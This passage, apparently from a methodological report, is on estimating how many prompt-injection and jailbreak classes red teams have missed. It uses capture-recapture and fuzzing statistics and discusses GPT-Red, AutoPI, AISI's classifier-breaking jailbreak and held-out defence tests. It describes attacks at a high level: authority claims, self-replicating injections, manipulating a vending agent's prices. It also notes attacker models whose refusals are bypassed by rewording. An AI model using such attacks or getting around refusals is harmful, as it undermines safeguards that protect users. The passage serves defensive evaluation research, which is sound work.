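The bound applies to expected values, so the estimate from a particular sample can exceed the true total. The estimate is also unstable with so few rare classes. If one of the three doubletons had been a singleton, it would have been about 42 instead of 36. A common correction for small samples replaces f1² / (2 × f2) with f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1)), which lowers the estimate from 36 to about 34.

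When most items have been found only once, even the lower bound on the total can be far above the number found. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent asked to estimate how many unique documents a source held from a small sample. The agent named capture-recapture as its method but never calculated the overlap, and it estimated about 100 documents. Its data already contained 391 different documents, of which 336 had appeared once and 51 twice. The Chao1 lower bound for these data is 391 + 336² / (2 × 51), or about 1,498.

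A related formula, Chao2, uses the number of sessions or teams in which each class appeared. If two teams list 18 and 15 classes, with nine in common, then 15 classes appear on only one list and nine on both. Chao2 gives 30.25, almost the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 30. If the teams have similar blind spots, the estimate of 30 is also better read as a lower bound.

It is easy to forget that these are lower bounds when they equal the number already found. Liyanage and colleagues tested seven such estimators on AFL++, a successor to the AFL fuzzer, by estimating how many basic blocks (short stretches of code) it could reach. The results for gif2png, a small image converter, were:

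| Length of run | Blocks found | Estimated total, all seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 465 | 465 to 466 |
| 3 hours | 479 | 479 to 480 |
| 1 day | 486 | 486 |
| 1 week | 506 | 506 |

After a day, all seven methods estimated that no blocks remained to be found, but the fuzzer then found 20 more. Liyanage and colleagues call this a false peak. For the video program FFmpeg, the highest estimate after one day was 17,237 blocks, but the fuzzer had found 22,555 after a week.

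AFL++ chooses inputs using earlier results, which violates the estimators' assumptions, but this does not fully explain the false peaks. False peaks also appeared early in simulated searches, where the researchers drew inputs independently from the frequencies they had recorded. Once these searches had run long enough, all seven estimates came within 3% of the total. The methods therefore work when the search is nearly complete, but the estimates alone are not enough to tell whether it is.

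The researchers also examined week-long runs on 32 widely used programs. On an ordinary time axis, such curves always seem to level off. When they plotted time on a logarithmic scale, where each step meant ten times as much searching, 31 of the 32 curves showed no sign of an upper limit. A red team that plots its discoveries by week may see the same false plateau.

### Why no sample fixes the total

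Two teams' lists fill three of the four cells in a table:

| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A found | 9 | 9 |
| A missed | 6 | ? |

The number of classes both teams missed depends on how strongly their discoveries are related. The odds ratio measures this by comparing B's odds of finding a class that A found with B's odds of finding one that A missed. If the teams are independent, the ratio is 1 and the missing number is 9 × 6 / 9 = 6. For any other ratio, the missing number is 6 times the ratio. The same three known numbers are therefore consistent with 12 remaining classes if the ratio is 2, or 30 if it is 5.

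An analyst could report a range by stating the largest plausible ratio, but choosing it requires outside evidence. In Theodoro's main experiment, where the records failed for different reasons, the ratio needed to get the right answer was between 0.83 and 1.29 in the middle half of runs. For the two GPT models that Yang and colleagues tested, the ratio was about 37. If the two red teams were as closely related as those models, about 220 classes would remain instead of six.

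Adding teams adds cells to the table, but the cell for classes that nobody found is always unobserved. Theodoro cites Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2024) for the general point that the data do not identify the total without an assumption that the same data cannot test. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Larger counts reduce sampling error but do not solve this problem, because two different totals can still fit the observed cells equally well.

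The same problem arises with one team. Suppose the 200 attacks came from a model with 36 classes, and compare it with a model that has 1,000 extra classes, each with a probability of one in ten million per successful attack. The extra classes have a combined probability of one in 10,000. The chance that none of them appears in 200 attacks is

(1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 98%

In those 98% of samples, the team cannot distinguish the two models. But if attackers collected a million successes from the same source, about 100 would belong to the extra classes, and nearly every one of those would be from a different class.

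The 98% stays the same if the same combined probability is spread over a million or a billion classes instead of 1,000. A method whose 95% upper limit is valid for every possible model must therefore allow for any number of extra classes after almost any sample of 200, so its limit must be infinite at least 93% of the time. A method that reliably gives a finite limit must rely on an assumption about how rare the unseen classes can be.

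Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by the ratio of a result's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and seeing none of the extra classes gives 0.98. In one of Kaur's examples, a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, and the two hypotheses are that its true rate of harm is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The ratio is 0.77, so even a perfect result barely favours the lower rate.

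Such rare classes matter little for this team's own search, because their combined probability is tiny. But a class that this team almost never finds could be common for an attacker who works differently. The sample of 200 supports the earlier limit of 3.2% on the share of any single unseen class, but no upper limit on how many classes exist.

### The data an estimate for language models would need

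A search of recent preprints found no published capture-recapture estimate for attacks on language models. Theodoro cites two related projects. One treated each way of auditing as a separate capture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of web applications was. The other used several language models to estimate the number of labelling errors in data, but its intervals, though valid, were too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

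*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports a figure that resembles an overlap between teams. An automated attacker found attacks from eight families across 18 combinations of agent, model and scenario. For an average pair of combinations, 34.5% of the families found in either appeared in both. This is close to the 37.5% for the two teams above (9 of 24), but the combinations are different targets, so the overlap is weak evidence of what two teams would both miss on a single target.

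*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares different settings of the same attack method against the same models. Pooling the settings raised the attacks' coverage by 18 to 33 percentage points over the best single setting, so one setting can miss a lot. But settings of one method, like red teams that use the same playbook, could all miss the same things.

Competition records may be the most promising source. CAISI says it will receive data from the competition it helped analyse, including the attack strategies participants submitted. With more than 400 participants, an analyst could count the classes that only one person found and those that exactly two people found, and calculate Chao2 for each of the 13 models. To do this properly, the analyst would need:

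- every class each participant found, including classes already known to others
- the exact version of the model and the participant's access to it
- the time and number of attempts each participant spent, including those who found nothing
- any guides, tools or tips that participants shared
- one sorting rule, applied to all the attacks by people who don't know who found them

A bug bounty that rewards only first reports loses the record of which attack classes were found more than once, which the overlap estimate needs. An organiser could also pay a smaller reward for independent repeats, provided participants could not see one another's submissions.

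Before relying on an estimate, the analyst could also split the participants by experience, use of automated tools, or language. Each split gives two lists of attack classes and another estimate of the total. If the estimates disagree widely, at least some of the groups are not independent or differ in what they find easy. Even if they agree, all the groups may miss the same attack classes.

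## What changes when the search method, the attacker or the target changes

The estimates so far assume that a red team draws its attacks from one unchanging source, which is true of few real searches. In *adaptive search*, the searcher uses earlier results to choose what to try next, so the odds of each discovery change. A plateau can then begin because the searcher keeps trying similar attacks and end because the searcher learned something.

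### Search that learns from its discoveries

Many modern fuzzers are adaptive. A *greybox* fuzzer alters example files at random and tracks which parts of the program each altered file reaches. If a file reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and later alters it too. A *blackbox* fuzzer does not track what its inputs reach and keeps altering the original examples.

Suppose a greybox fuzzer sends 10 million files to a program that rejects nearly all of them at an early check. When one file finally passes, the fuzzer saves it and starts altering it, and ten of the next 1,000 files each reach a piece of code that no other file has reached. If these are the only singletons, the Good-Turing estimate is 10 in 10 million, or one in a million, for the whole campaign, but 10 in 1,000, or 1%, for the latest 1,000 files. The whole-campaign estimate mostly reflects files sent before the fuzzer got past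 the check, so it doesn't describe the current search.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. They show that the chance of finding a specific error rises during a greybox campaign, and that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing greatly underestimate the risk. If a tester stops when the estimate drops below some limit, the campaign might need to be orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach that limit. Their test programs included six security-critical ones that had not crashed in the first billion inputs, the situation in which a tester would be most tempted to stop.

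AFL, which Böhme ran for a week on an image library, is also a greybox fuzzer. The estimate after 24 hours, less than one new path per million inputs, was therefore probably also too low.

Red teams have the same problem when they change tools or follow up a lead. Suppose the team with 200 attacks and six singletons used a new tool for its last 40 attacks, and four of the singletons came from those 40. The pooled estimate of the missing mass is still 3%, but the separate estimates are 4/40, or 10%, for the new tool and 2/160, or about 1%, for the old one. Four singletons are too few for a precise estimate, but a team that keeps the new tool should base its plans on 10% rather than 3%.

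### Discoveries that come in bunches

Good-Turing can also overestimate the risk. One input can reach hundreds of pieces of code, because a program that takes a branch runs all the code along it. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which 99 inputs have produced four singletons. The hundredth input enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of singletons jumps to 1,021. Dividing the singletons by the 100 inputs gives about 10, but a probability can't exceed 1. The result is actually an estimate of how many new pieces of code the next input will reach.

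Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. The example has three such inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input reaches anything new is 3%.

To test this, they switched off the feedback in AFL++, which made its inputs independent. They ran it 20 times on each of eight programs and made estimates throughout the first 24 hours. They then continued each run for another 24 hours to check how often new code actually appeared. The table shows when the chance of reaching new code fell below a chosen limit, and when each estimator's value for that chance did.

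| Program | Limit per input | Actual time | New estimator | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6 minutes | 7 minutes | 356 minutes |
| SQLite | 1 in 10,000 | 329 minutes | 348 minutes | Not within 24 hours |
| FreeType | 1 in 10,000 | 93 minutes | 92 minutes | 355 minutes |
| libpng | 1 in 10 million | 292 minutes | 539 minutes | 565 minutes |

Overall, a tester who relied on Good-Turing would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used the new estimator. The gain depends on how many discoveries come from the same input. After 24 hours in one FreeType run, 425 singletons came from only 59 inputs. In a libpng run, six singletons came from six inputs, so the two estimators agreed.

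The 2021 and 2025 results are compatible because they concern different departures from independent sampling. Feedback makes Good-Turing too low, and bunching makes it too high. A greybox fuzzer has both problems, and nobody has a good correction yet. When Lee and Böhme switched the feedback back on, they tried two estimators from the 2021 study:

- The reset estimator counts only singletons found since the fuzzer last saved a new file. It was too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program, and by about 2,600 on average. As Lee and Böhme write the formula, it divides these recent singletons by all the inputs in the campaign, which may be part of the reason.
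- The mean local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved file and averages them. It was too high by a factor of about 70. Correcting it for bunching reduced the factor to about 33.

Red-team discoveries also come in clusters. A tester who finds a way in and tries several variations in one session may find several new classes. Suppose the 200 attacks came from 40 sessions and all six singletons came from two of them. The team should expect an average of 6/40, or 0.15, new classes in its next session, but only a 2/40, or 5%, chance of finding any.

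In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues partly correct for adaptive bias. They take many short stretches of a greybox campaign, within which the odds change little, and shuffle the results inside each stretch. A shuffled stretch resembles a blackbox campaign, so the ordinary estimate applies to it. On logarithmic scales, the estimates fall roughly along a straight line, which can be extended to make a forecast. For four of five programs, this forecast's error was at least ten times lower than that of a standard forecast that ignores adaptation. But the method extrapolates from one fuzzer's recent progress, so it would not predict what happens after a change of tool.

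Another proposal is to wait until the number of singletons (f1) has fallen to the number of doubletons (f2), by which time feedback should add little. If all classes are equally common, f1 is an upper limit on the number of unseen classes from that point on. Chao1 gives a lower limit of f1/2 when f1 = f2, so the two limits would differ only by a factor of two. But the upper limit depends on the assumption that classes are equally common, which rules out the very rare classes that no sample would reveal.

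In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this stopping rule (*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*). They will compare fuzzing with and without coverage feedback, and will also use artificial programs for which they know the total amount of reachable code. They warn that adaptive bias may shrink, level off or grow again during a campaign.

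### Attackers that repeat themselves

A greybox fuzzer saves inputs that reach new code, whereas many automated red teamers learn from attacks that succeeded, and the easiest way to succeed again is to repeat the same attack. OpenAI has described this repetition as a common weakness of automated red teaming, along with the opposite problem, producing new attacks that don't work.

*AutoPI* shows how such a searcher can itself cause a plateau. It compares two searches for attacks on agents running on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in the AgentDojo benchmark. One search keeps rewriting a known attack that already works fairly well. The other tries every technique in a taxonomy of 34, then reworks the ones that failed. Each search could make up to 529 attempts per scenario.

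| Search | Techniques after 100 attempts | Techniques after 529 attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a known attack | 20 | 20 | 67.0% |
| Trying every technique | 24 | 31 | 42.9% |

The first search missed 14 techniques that worked, although it had found no new ones after attempt 100 and ran for more than 400 further attempts per scenario. It also broke more scenarios than its rival, so a developer might reasonably have thought it thorough. Three earlier automated attackers covered 28 of the 34 techniques on the list between them, and the broader search's 31 include the other six, so every listed technique appeared in at least one successful attack on the same target.

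*AutoPI* labels each successful attack by the techniques visible in its text. An attack can contain a technique that did not contribute to its success, so some of the 34 techniques may not work by themselves.

The overlap method from the previous section would have worked well here. The broader search and the three earlier attackers shared 25 techniques, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 31 × 28 / 25, or about 35. The searches worked in different ways, which helps the method. The taxonomy also has no more than 34 techniques, so this result is no evidence about techniques outside it.

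Training an attacker for success can further narrow the range of attacks it uses. In the same experiments, more than 99% of one trained attacker's successful attacks included a claim of authority. *AutoPI* also cites a comparison of two searches. The one that only refined successful attacks broke 45.5% of scenarios and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the one that only explored broke 40.0% and found 81.

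While developing GPT-Red, OpenAI trained an attacking model by self-play, in which the attacker and defending models learn at the same time. Wallace and colleagues report that with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. A red team's search against a single model may therefore level off partly because the searcher has specialised.

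Chance also affects what a search finds. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Their program saved promising situations and returned to them to explore further. Across 28 runs, the random seed, which sets the program's random choices, affected the results more than the settings the researchers were comparing.

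The experiment used two settings with five seeds each and produced between 0 and 16 findings per run. The settings averaged 1.8 and 4.6 findings, and neither consistently produced more than the other. The paper calls this an eightfold spread, but a range that starts at zero has no such ratio, and 16 is about 3.5 times the average for its setting. The paper also estimates that 70–90% of findings were false alarms. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the number of alarms was unstable, and provides much weaker evidence about real attacks. Still, a red team that ran the program once and got no findings could have concluded that the model was robust when the seed was just unlucky.

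With about 20 copies, each run with a different seed, the program had found 10 attacks of four types. With 100 copies, it had found 54 attacks but still only four types, because every copy searched in the same way.

### When a new searcher ends a quiet period

If plateaus often reflect the searcher's limits, a different searcher should find attacks soon after an earlier one has stopped. Two recent cases fit this prediction, although neither has a full discovery curve for the earlier search.

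In the first, OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection competition and let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Red on these scenarios or goals.

Some of this advantage came from access to the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red, which also had this access, did better still.

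The 84% is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red could break, and it could have broken all of those with known attack classes. The new class of direct prompt injection that an early version found is more important for the question of coverage. Another research group independently discovered the same class at about the same time, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find by then, even though earlier attack sets had missed it. In self-play, attacks of this kind appeared only late in training, after the defender had learned to resist the attacker's simpler ones.

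Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never tries. A developer who switches entirely from human red-teamers to GPT-Red could therefore miss classes that the humans would have found, even though GPT-Red is the stronger searcher.

The second case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presents a fully automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. The method succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human red teamers had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours.

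Before AISI's result, human testers had found one full break in 3,700 hours. If they find full breaks at a steady rate, that count is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 780 hours. The chance of another full break in the next 100 hours of similar testing was therefore probably no more than 12%. That forecast may still be correct, but it would have been wrong to claim that no other universal jailbreak existed.

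Once AISI had the method, finding the jailbreak took about 660,000 queries and $330. Participants in Anthropic's bounty against its last-generation classifiers made a similar number of queries in total, 695,000. But developing the method took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

AISI also developed and ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, repeatedly triggering the safeguards would probably have led to a ban long before the attack succeeded. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop attackers who have less skill and fewer queries. AISI also defeated OpenAI's GPT-5 classifier, and both companies have since added specific countermeasures. These facts matter a great deal for a claim about severity, because they make the attack less likely to cause harm in practice, but much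 less for a claim about how many classes remain, because the class existed throughout the 3,700 hours.

### Stronger attackers

A red team can also stop finding new attacks because its targets have become more capable than its attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. They found that more capable models were better attackers, and that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A company that keeps the same automated attacker while improving its products should therefore expect fewer discoveries each year, even if a stronger attacker could still find as many weaknesses as before.

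OpenAI compared two attackers, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, on the same coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. Each attacker could carry lessons from one task to the next, and OpenAI ran each three times. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. GPT-5.5's results alone would therefore have shown a plateau even though several more successful attacks remained to be found.

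A plateau is harder to interpret when nobody has tried a stronger attacker. *AutoPI* attacked agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 scenarios. A fixed, known attack succeeded in four of them at the first attempt. The broader search had succeeded in only six after up to 529 attempts per scenario. Haiku 5.5 may have few weaknesses of this kind, or Qwen3.6-35B, which wrote the attacks, may have been too weak to find them. *AutoPI* used the same attacking model throughout, which makes results comparable across targets but leaves both explanations open. Repeating the test with a more capable attacker would help to distinguish between them.

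### Attackers who keep attacks to themselves

A discovery curve includes only reported attacks. Criminals have a reason to keep a good attack secret, since a developer who learns of it will try to block it. Bounty hunters may withhold an attack if they expect a higher reward later or can use it against several companies.

Withholding reports distorts the record most for severe attacks, if those are the ones worth hiding. Suppose five people each find a mild class and five each find a severe one, and finders report the mild class 90% of the time and the severe one 10% of the time. The mild class is almost certain to appear in the record, while the severe one has a 59% chance of never appearing. If it does appear, it will most likely appear just once, so a class that several attackers know will look rare. Estimates based on how many classes were reported exactly once or twice cannot correct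 for this, because a class that many people found but few reported looks the same in the record as one that few people found.

Researchers withhold attacks too, usually for good reasons. AISI shared its results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publication but has not released its attack texts, its code or some details of its method. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and *AutoPI* leaves it out of its comparison because no code was public. An attack set drawn from published research, such as the one MLCommons uses, will therefore tend to lack the newest attacks.

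An AI attacker can leave out attacks without anyone intending it. The model that writes attacks for *AutoPI* sometimes refuses because it mistakes the request for real malicious activity, so the software rewords the request and tries again. If a red team's model consistently refuses to write one class of attack, the team may never test that class, and a log that records only failed and successful attacks would not show the gap. Red teams should therefore log the attacking model's refusals separately from attacks that the target resisted.

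### New tools and new targets

Giving a model a new tool can make new attacks possible. An attacker cannot make a chatbot that only writes text delete a file or send an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that reads web pages and can click and type in the user's browser, which OpenAI says makes it a higher-value target. A plateau found by testing the same model as a chatbot would be weak evidence that the attack set covers attacks on the agent.

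Such targets can appear quickly. One example is a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent managed stock and prices and took orders from staff. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack relied on a false claim of authority, which is an old technique, but the harm was possible only because the agent controlled prices and orders. Sorting attacks by mechanism would add no new class here, but sorting them by consequence might add three.

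Some attack classes depend on several agents passing text to one another. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in simulations, GPT-Red found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files.

Defences also change the target. When Bhatt and colleagues added a filter that looked for suspicious text, up to 100 copies of their program found only one type of attack, compared with four without the filter. But a longer search with a filter, elsewhere in the same study, found three types, so the plateau at one type seems to have depended partly on how long each copy searched.

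A defence can create a new weakness. *AutoPI* cites a case where Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text a user had pasted. A team that tested only tool results after the change would have seen an improvement and missed the new weakness.

A list of attacks found on one model also may not transfer fully to another. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine defending models and replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight, where they did not always work. When a developer releases a new version, the old attacks are still useful for checking that earlier fixes hold, but the team needs to start a new discovery curve. Adding the new version's results to the old curve would count many familiar classes as repeats and make the search look more complete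 than it is.

### How much a success rate of 0.05% shows

Developers have a reasonable reply to all this. A new searcher may well find attacks that earlier ones missed, but the developer can then train the model to resist them. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 0.05% for direct injections. OpenAI also reports large improvements in other tests of GPT-5.6:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
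|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
| The new class that an early version of GPT-Red found | Below 10% |
| Attacks and scenarios kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | 0% |

The improvement is real, since the new class had succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The figures for attacks kept out of training also overstate the weakness somewhat, because some test cases are ambiguous or mislabeled, so no model could score perfectly.

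The 0.05% could be a temporary low, however. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5 and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise an attack after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded, but OpenAI had not trained it to find the new model's weaknesses. During self-play, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. OpenAI could test whether the rate would rise again by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and repeating the measurement.

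An average success rate can also hide an attack class that works every time. If GPT-Red used such a class in only one attempt in 2,000 and everything else failed, its success rate would be 0.05%. An attacker who noticed this would use that class in every attempt. Even without such a class, someone who made 2,000 independent attempts at a 0.05% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

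The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections, while many of the attacks that matter most for agents are indirect. OpenAI has also trained GPT-Red less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so its failures in those areas are weaker evidence. A defence trained on one attacker's output should do best against that attacker. The rates of 11% to nearly 50% on held-out material are therefore a better guide than the 0.05% to how the defence handles unfamiliar attacks, even though GPT-Red generated some of that material.

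## Testing coverage with held-out attacks

A team can test whether its attack set covers the attack space by freezing the set, obtaining attacks that played no part in building it, and checking how well the set covers them. The gap between GPT-5.6's results on GPT-Red's attacks and on held-out ones suggests that the test attacks also need to be new to the defence.

### Two measurements that can disagree

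The test produces two numbers. The *miss rate* is the share of held-out attacks whose class is not in the attack set. The *failure rate* is the share that beat a defence built on the set. Suppose a team obtains 100 attacks that all work on the undefended model:

| | Defence stopped it | Attack beat the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Class already in the set | 84 | 6 |
| Class missing from the set | 7 | 3 |

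The miss rate is 10% and the failure rate is 9%, but they mostly concern different attacks. Six of the nine successful attacks belong to classes the team already knew, so a longer list of classes would not have revealed them. The defence also stopped seven of the ten attacks that belong to missing classes, although nobody had prepared it for them.

Real defences show both kinds of disagreement. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected parts of a model's attention mechanism. When trained only on plain harmful requests, which cover no jailbreak classes, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written and automatically optimised jailbreaks to the training data raised the average to 96.6%.

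*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic classifier trained to block prompts that ask the model to disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that disguised answers were one of two kinds of attack that got past that generation of classifiers. The developers knew about this class of attack, but their defence did not stop every attack in it.

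A defence can lower the success rate of attacks without fully blocking any attack method. *AutoPI* cites tests of three defences against prompt injection. A filter called PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

### Attacks from a later date

A team can hold out attacks by date. It builds its set from all attacks known up to a cutoff date and tests the set on attacks that appear later, which can include ideas nobody had at the cutoff.

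In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

This is fairly encouraging for coverage, since a detector trained on one month of data caught most of the jailbreaks that circulated for the rest of the year. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests. That works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. The dataset covers single prompts that people wrote by hand and could reuse for many purposes. Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

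Old attacks can also reappear in the later months. Piet and colleagues took some of their jailbreaks from a website where users voted on them, and sampled these for each day in proportion to their votes. A popular jailbreak from the first month could therefore turn up again in the ninth. If nine in ten of the late jailbreaks were repeats and the detector caught every repeat, missing 5.5% overall would mean missing 55% of the new ones. To test for new classes, a team should count each attack only at its first appearance.

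The language model behind a defence can also leak information about later attacks into the test. If a team cuts off its attack set in January but builds its defence on a model released in June, that model may have learned about those attacks from its training data.

### Attacks from a family left out

A team with no time to wait can leave out one family of attacks, build the defence on the others, test it on the missing family, and repeat this for each family. This shows whether the defence relies on features that the families share.

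*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. With each of four attack families held out in turn, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms. It missed roughly one attack in 1,000 from one family and none from the other three.

All four families have the same goal, which may make them easier to recognise than a new kind of jailbreak would be. Four families are also a small sample, however many attacks each contains. If we count each family as one independent trial, four successes out of four are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detector that fails on about half of all new families.

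Some attack families also closely resemble each other. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve families, three of which are versions of one persuasion method written by different models. Training a detector on two of those three and holding out the third would hardly test it on a new kind of attack. In another family, the prompts all made the same request and differed mainly in the text added to it, so the researchers built a replacement with 850 distinct requests.

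Averages across attack families can hide serious gaps. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some detectors were good at ranking attacks above harmless prompts but caught few attacks from some families when the false-alarm rate was limited. Changing a detector's reference examples to catch more attacks from one family could make it catch fewer from another. A team that patches a weakness against one family should therefore retest the others.

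A high detection rate may also come from flagging too much. The researchers set one detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. At the same setting, it flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Held-out results are hard to compare unless they include the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic.

### Attacks from another finder

Red-teamers have favourite tricks, so a defence trained on one person's attacks may learn that person's habits. Cunningham and colleagues tested for this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used to train a classifier. The best version of their low-compute probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks.

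These finders were new to the classifiers, but they were still red-teamers looking for the same kind of weapons information. Independent finders are most useful for testing coverage if they have not read the team's list of classes and also bring different skills, tools and sources, as the outside experts who broke the two-stage system did.

Test data can leak into the defence even when the attacks come from new finders. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers using the weights that worked best on the test set. This makes the combined results look too good, though probably only slightly, because equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair.

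*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses a weaker hold-out. The test set has 100 jailbreaks from a public collection of prompts found online, and the jailbreaks in the training dataset came from the same collection. The test prompts may all differ from the training prompts, but the same people collected both from the same sources.

### Eighteen missing papers

Iyer and colleagues found direct support for coverage in an independent survey. Their collection lacked 18 of the 26 relevant papers the survey cited, but their taxonomy already contained the techniques from all 18.

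This is a good result, and it suggests that a list of techniques can be much more complete than the reading behind it.

Even if the 18 papers were a random sample, finding no misses would rule out only miss rates above about 15% at 95% confidence, because 0.85^18 is about 5%.

The 18 papers were not quite a random sample. Their techniques entered the taxonomy through papers that cited them, and a technique known well enough to appear in a survey is also more likely to be cited elsewhere. The survey and the taxonomy could therefore both miss the same obscure techniques, just as two red teams can share blind spots. Both would also miss any attack that nobody has published.

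The sorting method also made it less likely that an attack would be recorded as fitting no leaf. Gemini had instructions to return exactly one leaf for each attack, and some leaves are very broad. Experts checked 200 of its placements and found two items that were not attacks, which Gemini had still assigned to leaves. A harder test would use only attacks first published after the taxonomy was finished and let the sorters answer "none of these".

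### New attacks from a familiar generator

A team can also generate fresh attacks with the program or model that produced its original set. Most of these will test new wording rather than new classes, because the generator still tends to produce the same kinds of attack.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal et al., 2026) uses a language model to write thousands of attacks from a description of what the target should refuse. It counts a successful prompt as unique if the prompt shares few enough pairs of adjacent words with earlier ones. This removes near-copies, but two prompts can share hardly any word pairs and still use the same trick.

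Hu and colleagues report that their attack method remained effective after further safety training had addressed the risks from an earlier round of its attacks. This result is damaging because the defence failed against a source of attacks its developers already knew. We would have learned much less if the defence had succeeded, since a different generator might have used other classes of attack.

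The clearest leak occurs when the model that generates the attacks is closely related to the model being tested. Maple and colleagues disclose that one of their attacks used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and that they also tested a compressed version of that model. This could make the compressed model look unfairly weak. The attack contributed about one-eleventh of that model's results under attack, so if the model's overall rate of unsafe responses was R, removing the attack could lower the rate by at most (1 − R)/10, or eight percentage points for a rate of 20%. Maple and colleagues calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

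Holding out models instead of attacks tests whether known attacks transfer to new targets. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used eight known attack methods and four small models to build sets of attack prompts, then tried the sets on other models. The most effective set succeeded 81.8% of the time on average. This shows that known attacks can transfer, but it can't show whether the eight methods leave out any attack classes.

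### Defences against attacks they had not seen

Sharma and colleagues ran one of the largest held-out tests of a defence in their 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers. They made 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques and text transformations that they had not used to vary their training data. Some attempts were entirely new jailbreaks, and some specifically targeted systems with classifiers. The model guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of the attempts, while the same model without them refused 14%.

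That is strong evidence that a defence can generalise beyond the techniques used to train it. It is weaker evidence about attacks from other people, because the same company built both the defence and the test. The researchers also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the 95% is somewhat too high. The 5,681 attempts all concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so they are far from independent.

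A more worrying result is the one that *AutoPI* cites, in which training on attacks clustered on two templates made an unseen family more successful. It comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed attacks and on others that an attacking model had generated. The full results are more mixed:

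| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
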